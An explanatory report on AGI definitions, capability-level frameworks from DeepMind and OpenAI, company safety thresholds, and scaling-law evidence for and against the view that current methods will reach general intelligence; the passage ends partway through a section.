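# Artificial general intelligence: an extension of current AI or a different kind of system, and the record of past predictions

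## What do people mean by AGI, by capability levels and by a difference in kind?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions differ on how well and how independently it must do them, and on how efficiently it must learn them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI would be an extension of current AI or a different kind of system. Some think further development of current methods will lead to AGI, and they often describe the route as a series of capability levels, from limited systems to general or superhuman ones. Others think AGI requires a property or design that current methods won't supply, however much they improve. People have also long argued about how seriously to take any announcement about AGI, since general intelligence has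 been called imminent since the 1950s. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from people using the same words for different things.

### From the Dartmouth proposal to "AGI"

The goal of AGI is older than the term. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months the following summer. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves, none of which is confined to one task. Tewari (2026) recounts in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep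 the new field apart from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

The four proposers thought that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Many people who hold the extension view today would say nearly the opposite, that the main obstacle is machine capacity.

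Over the following decades, most of the field worked on programs for single tasks, or "narrow AI". Ben Goertzel, who later organised the first AGI conferences, said in an interview that he took his doctorate in mathematics because computer science departments in the 1980s favoured such narrow work (Muehlhauser 2013, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*). When he and Bruce Klein held a first workshop in 2006, Goertzel found that many researchers had been pursuing general intelligence quietly, for fear of harming their reputations.

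By then he had a name for it. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, explains why the editors did not settle for "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already attached the phrase to a claim about whether machines have minds. (The date is uncertain by a year: Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, put his suggestion in 2001.)

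None of them knew that Gubrud (1997) had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Goertzel and Pennachin's book instead described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. Current definitions still divide roughly by whether they focus on a machine's ability to take over a person's work, as Gubrud's did, or on its ability to cope with the unfamiliar, as Goertzel and Pennachin's did.

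In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term AGI as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative, used to separate colleagues doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games.

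### The systems and the tests

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers usually train these models further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters.

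A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The harness is the software around the model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the non-profit ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

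It is unclear which of those numbers measures the model's "real" ability. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model for what its tools add to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because companies often do not disclose its inner workings and because people will use it with its tools attached. The resulting score describes the model and its harness together, so quoting it without naming the harness leaves out part of the result.

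### Three definitions of AGI

The most influential definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new. The standard is demanding, since the system must outperform people with little supervision. It is also vague, because OpenAI does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or to their value, or whether physical work counts.

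In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with cognitive abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this across ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, and combine the results into a percentage score. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and say explicitly that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

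ARC Prize defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", where learning efficiency means how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill. The definition is based on a theory by François Chollet, the software engineer who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks. It uses learning efficiency rather than skill because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, so skill alone is weak evidence that the system can handle a new one. ARC Prize considers automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but rejects it as a definition of AGI.

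One system can satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of worked examples from every office occupation, until it outperforms human accountants, programmers and lawyers. If those occupations make up most economically valuable work, the model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. But it falls far short of ARC Prize's definition if it needs another million examples for each new occupation. It may also fall short of the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for instance because it cannot remember last week's conversation or keep time to music, both of which they test. A machine with exactly the abilities of one well-educated adult would fully meet their definition but fail OpenAI's, because it could not outperform surgeons or tax lawyers without years of further study.

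Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formula that shows where such definitions part ways. He measures the generality of a system $A$ as its average score over a mix of tasks:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the mix $\mu$, $\Pi$ is the scoring rule, and $B$ is the budget of computation, memory, examples, time and tools that the system may use. In these terms, OpenAI's definition weights tasks by economic value and scores the system against human workers. Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten abilities equal weight. ARC Prize uses unfamiliar tasks and, above all, keeps the budget of examples small.

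Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI with no stated tasks or budget is undefined rather than false. The logic is right, but the objection may be less damaging than it sounds, because people who talk about AGI usually have a rough mix of tasks in mind, such as "the things people do now". That is enough to rule out a chess program but not to settle close cases, and by late 2026 the cases had become close.

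Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release of Astra the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out. Within about the same ten days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put progress at 80%. Brockman himself described AGI as now more of a spiritual concept (all three remarks are in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, a 2026 article from the Chinese business site Huxiu). Critics such as Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think the vagueness is convenient for people raising money.

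### Generality and level

Generality, the breadth of tasks a system can do, is separate from level, which is how well it does any one of them. Musser contrasts two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them about nearly anything.

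Game-playing programs are narrow, like the calculator. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm, but it needed separate training for each game, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. ARC Prize cites systems that beat humans at poker, chess and Go, and slightly overstates their narrowness by saying that researchers had to rebuild them for each new game.

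A system can be more advanced because it is broader, because it is better at what it already does, or both, so ranking systems requires combining the two somehow. The best-known attempt, the Levels of AGI framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, rates breadth and performance separately. People often talk about levels more loosely. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability" without listing any levels, and uses "AGI" without repeating the charter's definition.

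People have also been merging the two dimensions in ordinary usage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or consciousness. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that Tewari opposes. Under that usage, the label covers even narrow programs, including ones far below human ability. This report uses superintelligence in its older sense.

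### What "a shift in kind" can mean

Someone who calls AGI a difference in kind may be claiming that it needs a different design, that a system gains a new property past some threshold, or that the change will be abrupt. These claims are independent, but people tend to conflate them.

Mike Knoop, the co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in Sequoia Capital's interview *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that scale alone will not produce AGI and that researchers need new architectures and learning algorithms. He nevertheless said he expects progress to be incremental. His position does not require a threshold either, because he wants the new designs to learn more efficiently, and efficiency comes in degrees.

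Agüera y Arcas describes the opposite case, in which AI crosses a threshold without a new design. He argues that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. In his account, language models crossed that threshold while doing what they had always done, predicting the next word. Predicting words that well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser notes that brain damage in humans can destroy language and leave mathematics and chess intact, so it is not obvious that other abilities depend on language. Agüera y Arcas replies that these abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models. Whether or not he is right, it is coherent to hold that language models gained a new property through more of the same method.

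A threshold can also be crossed slowly. Most children take years to learn to read, but being able to learn from any book in the house is clearly a new property.

Progress can be abrupt without a new design or a new property. If a company trained its existing design with a hundred times the computation in one step instead of the usual several, the next release could look like a leap, even though every ability in it might be a stronger version of one the previous model had. On a smaller scale, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose 37 points when the harness changed and the model stayed the same.

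The extension view and the different-kind view directly disagree only about whether AGI needs a different design. Someone who expects current methods to reach AGI can consistently accept thresholds and sudden jumps. If a model of the present design suddenly gains a new ability, that is not evidence that AGI needs another design, and if anything it is slight evidence against the idea. Steady improvement on a benchmark does not prove the extension view either, because a method can keep improving at what the benchmark covers without ever acquiring an ability that the benchmark leaves out.

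## How do the frameworks that rank AI by levels work?

Most later attempts to rank AI by levels borrow from a Google DeepMind paper or argue with it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, went through nine existing accounts of AGI and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. They drew out six principles that they think any definition should follow:

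1. Define AGI by what a system can do, not by how it does it. The system does not have to think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Require performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, because they could attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues answer that a model whose code or mathematics is unreliable is not there yet.
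3. Count cognitive tasks and leave out physical ones. Metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are essential.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of that job.
5. Test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe the path to AGI and not only its end point.

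### The grid of performance and generality

The framework is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
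| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
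| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is superintelligence) |

The levels from Competent upwards compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people fluent in English. This makes the thresholds much harder to meet than they look, and Morris and colleagues do not always keep to them. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although most people are not skilled at drawing.

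Unlike the other levels, Level 0 also depends on whether something is AI at all, not on how well it performs. A calculator is therefore at Level 0 even though it beats every human at arithmetic.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore placed the chatbots at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". The name can mislead, since an Emerging AGI is not an AGI by most definitions. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions, and they put the standard in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional.

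### How much is "most"?

A general system earns a level by reaching its threshold on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks of equal weight, and a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 92 of them and at the 20th percentile on the other eight. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that counts as "most", and $t_L$ the percentile that level $L$ requires. Then

$$\text{level} = \max\{L : \text{share of tasks at or above } t_L \geq q\}$$

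If $q$ is 90%, the system is an Expert AGI because it reaches the 90th percentile on enough tasks. It is not Exceptional because it never reaches the 99th. If $q$ is 95%, at least three of the weak tasks have to be included, so the system drops to Emerging (assuming the 20th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person). No value of $q$ makes it Competent, because it reaches the 90th percentile on every task where it reaches the 50th.

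Morris and colleagues do not choose a value. They mention a 90% rule as an example but hesitate to adopt it, and they expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%. Both values above fit that description, so the same system can receive ratings two levels apart under the published framework.

The choice of tasks also affects the rating. If another designer splits each of the eight weak tasks into two, the same system passes 92 tasks out of 108, or 85%, and fails the 90% rule. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills is compulsory and is one of the eight weak tasks, the system is not an Expert AGI, however well it does on everything else.

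AI systems are better at some things than others, so a single label is less informative than the mixture of levels a system has reached. The 2023 paper recommended that each model's documentation set out this mixture.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate the independence people give a system on a separate scale from its ability. At Autonomy Level 0, a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 5, AI is, in order, a tool, a consultant that acts when called on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads the work while a person guides it, and a fully autonomous agent.

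"Levels of AGI" says that greater ability "unlocks" more autonomy, but people don't have to use it. The paper suggests that an Emerging AGI would probably make a good consultant and might manage as a collaborator, but full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. People may have good reasons to choose less autonomy than the technology permits. For instance, someone learning to drive needs a car that does not drive itself.

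OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be autonomous, so a highly capable system that always waits for instructions would not qualify. Under the DeepMind framework, it could still count as an Exceptional AGI.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has a scale of its own, which ranks types of work instead of degrees of skill. It presented the scale to employees in July 2024 as a work in progress, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. The stages are:

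1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organization.

The levels are worded loosely enough to change how a system ranks. The company document quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describes an innovator as AI that can "aid in invention", which is much easier than inventing. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, arguably fits that description, although it cannot hold a conversation and so has not reached stage one.

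It is also unclear where AGI belongs on this scale, a question Goldman (2024) raises in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. Altman has said OpenAI uses the stages partly because the word AGI has become overloaded. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the upper stages describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI. That seems right for the fifth stage at least, since no single person can do the work of a whole organization.

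When OpenAI introduced the scale, it told its staff that it was at stage one and close to stage two. Two months later it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Altman said o1 had brought the company to the beginning of stage two, and that this would enable stage three "relatively quickly" (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024).

Several of OpenAI's major announcements in 2026 used other milestones. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Built for broad benefit* divides the company's history into three phases, the first being research toward AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified,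 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In that account, he did not say which stage Astra had reached.

The stages have not arrived neatly in order, because AI was contributing to discoveries before people could leave it alone for a working day. Stage three requires days of independent action. The research intern can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI reported that its researchers still had to step in often. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. Meanwhile, Astra had helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which is stage-four work under the looser wording and perhaps under the stricter one.

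### From a level to a profile

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, which describes a system by its abilities rather than giving it an overall level. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

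To assess a system, researchers would give it many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that could not have appeared in its training data. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. If a system beat 95% of them at reasoning and 20% at learning, the profile would show both figures, whereas a single level would hide one.

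Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They do not specify a profile that would count as AGI. They think even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

The two DeepMind frameworks base their percentiles on different groups of people. The 2023 framework compared systems with people skilled at each task, so a Competent system had to match the median translator at translation. The 2026 framework compares them with adults in general, most of whom cannot translate at all. A system could therefore be above the 2026 median in all ten faculties and still fall well short of Competent AGI as defined in 2023. The new baseline is closer to the everyday idea of human-level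 intelligence, but the old one is more useful for judging whether a system could replace a professional.

A profile does not get rid of the problem of "most tasks" either, because each faculty's score has to combine results from many tasks. A model that reasons very well about algebra and badly about seating plans would get a single score for reasoning. Still, ten scores give more detail than one, and they let a reader see which faculty is holding a system back.

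The larger difficulty is that many of the tests do not exist yet. When Google DeepMind announced the framework, it opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the worst coverage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The gap in learning tests matters because ARC Prize treats learning as the core of general intelligence.

### Degrees of generality

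A profile gives more detail about performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want more detail about generality. They call the DeepMind levels a valuable starting point, but argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that regulators need to know how general a system is before they can predict its effects. (Their summary of the 2023 paper lists "ChatGPT4.5" among the Emerging systems. The paper has ChatGPT, and GPT-4.5 did not come out until 2025.)

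They replace the two columns with six grades. G.0 means no ability. A G.1 system masters one task but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related ones, and a G.2 system masters a family of related tasks. G.3 covers several domains that require different abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

The finer scale separates systems that Morris and colleagues would group together as narrow on the DeepMind grid. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is G.1, while a Waymo driverless car is G.2 because driving involves several related tasks. The scale works less well at the upper levels, which are the ones at issue in the debate about AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give G.3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although they rate the latter as clearly more capable in other respects. To reach G.4, a system has to cover the "majority" of domains, which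 again raises the question of what counts as most.

Generality is only one of their four dimensions. The others are autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals, and efficacy, meaning how much it can affect its surroundings. Waymo's car ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on these three but below it on generality, so which system is more advanced depends on which dimensions matter more.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

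Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses for driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the same scale for AI autonomy. The SAE scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car drives itself in all conditions. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3 it drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no driver, but still drives itself only under certain conditions.

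These levels describe how a car and a person divide the work of driving, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 system might work on every motorway in a country, while a Level 4 system might work only in part of one city. Manufacturers also don't have to go through the levels in sequence. In its 2014 summary of the first edition, SAE stated that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction.

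Waymo skipped some of the levels. When it was still Google's self-driving car project, it tested a motorway assistance feature on employees in about 2013. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the testers had stopped paying attention, and that one had fallen asleep. The company gave up on assistance and set out to build a car that needs no driver. Tesla is instead trying to develop the driver assistance in its customers' cars into a driverless service.

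The driving levels are a reasonable classification but a poor guide to how anyone gets from one level to the next. Waymo's history shows that a company can reach a high level without first selling a product at the level below. It does not show that driverless cars are a different kind of technology from driver assistance, since both have to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. The analogy fits OpenAI's stages better than DeepMind's, because the definition of an innovator doesn't require a system to be an agent first, while any system at the 90th percentile has by definition passed the 50th.

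### Levels that trigger safeguards

Reaching a level in these frameworks has so far led only to debate, but AI companies also use thresholds that commit them to act. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, at about the same time as the DeepMind paper. It modeled the policy's levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. According to Morris and colleagues, each level specifies which dangerous capabilities a model may have and how the company should contain or deploy it.

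Under OpenAI's equivalent, nearing such a level can reduce a model's computing capacity and delay its release. On August 7, 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra could cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments, and in the following week the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. The company also delayed Astra's release for more safety testing and restricted its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

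Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold on the strength of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". (Five days earlier the independent evaluator METR had estimated that the company's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.)

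This is sensible for a safety policy, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for proof may be too late. But it means that "Anthropic has met its threshold" is partly a forecast, so the statement doesn't establish what existing models can do, and it isn't wrong just because they fall short. The forecast relies on the next models continuing the trend of the current ones, which is close to what the extension view claims.

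### Does one route connect the levels?

Morris and colleagues define their levels by what systems do, not by how they work. A completely new design that reached Expert AGI would go into the same cell of their grid as a much larger ChatGPT with the same scores. The grid is therefore not evidence that further development of the same kind of system will take today's AI from Level 1 to Level 2 and beyond, although their phrase "the path to AGI" slightly encourages that reading.

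The narrow column shows that a system's level reveals little about its design. Deep Blue and AlphaGo share a cell, but Deep Blue relied on fast search and on rules for judging chess positions that people had largely written or tuned, while AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions from professional games and from playing against itself. Go programs did not reach that cell by scaling up Deep Blue. Researchers also did not get to ChatGPT by improving SHRDLU or Siri, although all three handle language and appear on the grid.

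In the general column, only one level above zero contained any systems in 2023, so there was no record of how a system gets from one general level to the next. If a developer took a single design from Emerging to Expert by scaling it and training it further, that would be strong evidence for the extension view. But that evidence would come from how the developer built the system, and two developers could build their systems in quite different ways and report the same level.

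## Why do some researchers expect current methods to lead to general intelligence?

People who hold the extension view argue mainly from how developers build AI systems, not from how capable those systems are now. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques AI companies use are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from one simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, a better predictor improves everything built on it. The question is then how much better predictors can get, and what the improvement makes possible.

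### Scaling laws

Developers first train a large language model only to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. They measure its prediction error, or loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Developers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. They repeat this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text and average the results. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

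Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss $L$ falls as a power of the computation $C$ that goes into training, provided the developer chooses a suitable model size and has enough data:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Using ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89. Using a hundred times the computation cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the computation. The returns diminish steeply, but the pattern was very regular and held while computation grew about a hundred-million-fold.

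Two of their other findings support the extension view. The network's proportions hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, so, at least within pretraining, scale improved learning efficiency, which is ARC Prize's criterion for AGI.

Two years later a DeepMind team corrected the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional computation on larger models, so that a developer with ten times as much would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters that they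 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Their formula also includes a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. $E$ is the part of the error that no predictor could remove, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

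Developers no longer follow this recipe closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as the most efficient use of training computation, but notes that some developers use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is no accepted explanation of why loss follows a power law. Without one, it is hard to know how far the trend will continue.

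### Why a small fall in error might matter

An 11% improvement from ten times the computation may matter more than it seems to, because improvements compound over a long text. According to OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed test set, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, while the later model gave it 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the correct text about ten billion times as much probability ($e^{0.23 \times 100}$).

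A small drop in average loss can also reflect a whole new skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and learning to multiply raises the probability a model gives those answers from 1% to 99%. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Grammar and common phrases help with almost every token, so a model learns them early. More of the remaining improvement then comes from tokens that depend on facts or reasoning, which would make the later, smaller gains more valuable. Better prediction could therefore bring large gains in ability, though it won't necessarily do so.

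### What drives progress now

Better pretraining was not the main source of progress between 2023 and late 2025, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of GPT-5.2 was close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. (The comparison may be off, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during that period and may not have corrected for it.)

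Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. GPT-4o and o1 show its effect. They have about the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) takes these figures from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pretraining loss is not affected by the reinforcement learning that follows.

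The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, scores at a fixed pretraining loss still rise about half as fast as the best scores in that group. About half of the group's progress therefore seems to come from something other than better prediction of text, though Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' models.

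Progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

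Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. On that description, all three extend one method, although critics dispute whether reasoning models should count as an extension. One of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI examined showed no speed-up, which is a difficulty for the extension view. That measure uses a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the recent acceleration may be improvement at the kinds of task that companies train for, rather than a gain in general ability.

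### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument for the extension view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have outperformed other approaches "by a large margin". In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but then progress stalls and a simpler method does better by using far more search or learning.

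Most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game when a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes these results to computation getting cheaper over periods slightly longer than a typical research project. A researcher who treats the available computation as fixed will therefore overrate hand-built knowledge.

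Chess supports Sutton's argument less cleanly than he suggests, since Deep Blue also relied on largely hand-written rules. But the overall pattern is hard to dispute, and it counts against the view that AGI requires programmers to write in concepts such as space or objects. It is much weaker evidence that language models are the method that will keep scaling. Sutton's whole essay is compatible with the view that a new learning algorithm will replace today's models. He wants systems that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that "contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

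### From predicting language to general ability

Scaling laws concern a single task, prediction, so they don't by themselves show that a system becomes more general as it gets better at that task. Agüera y Arcas argues that it does because language is "AGI-complete", meaning that predicting it well takes broad knowledge of the world. In their 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, rely more on what the models could already do.

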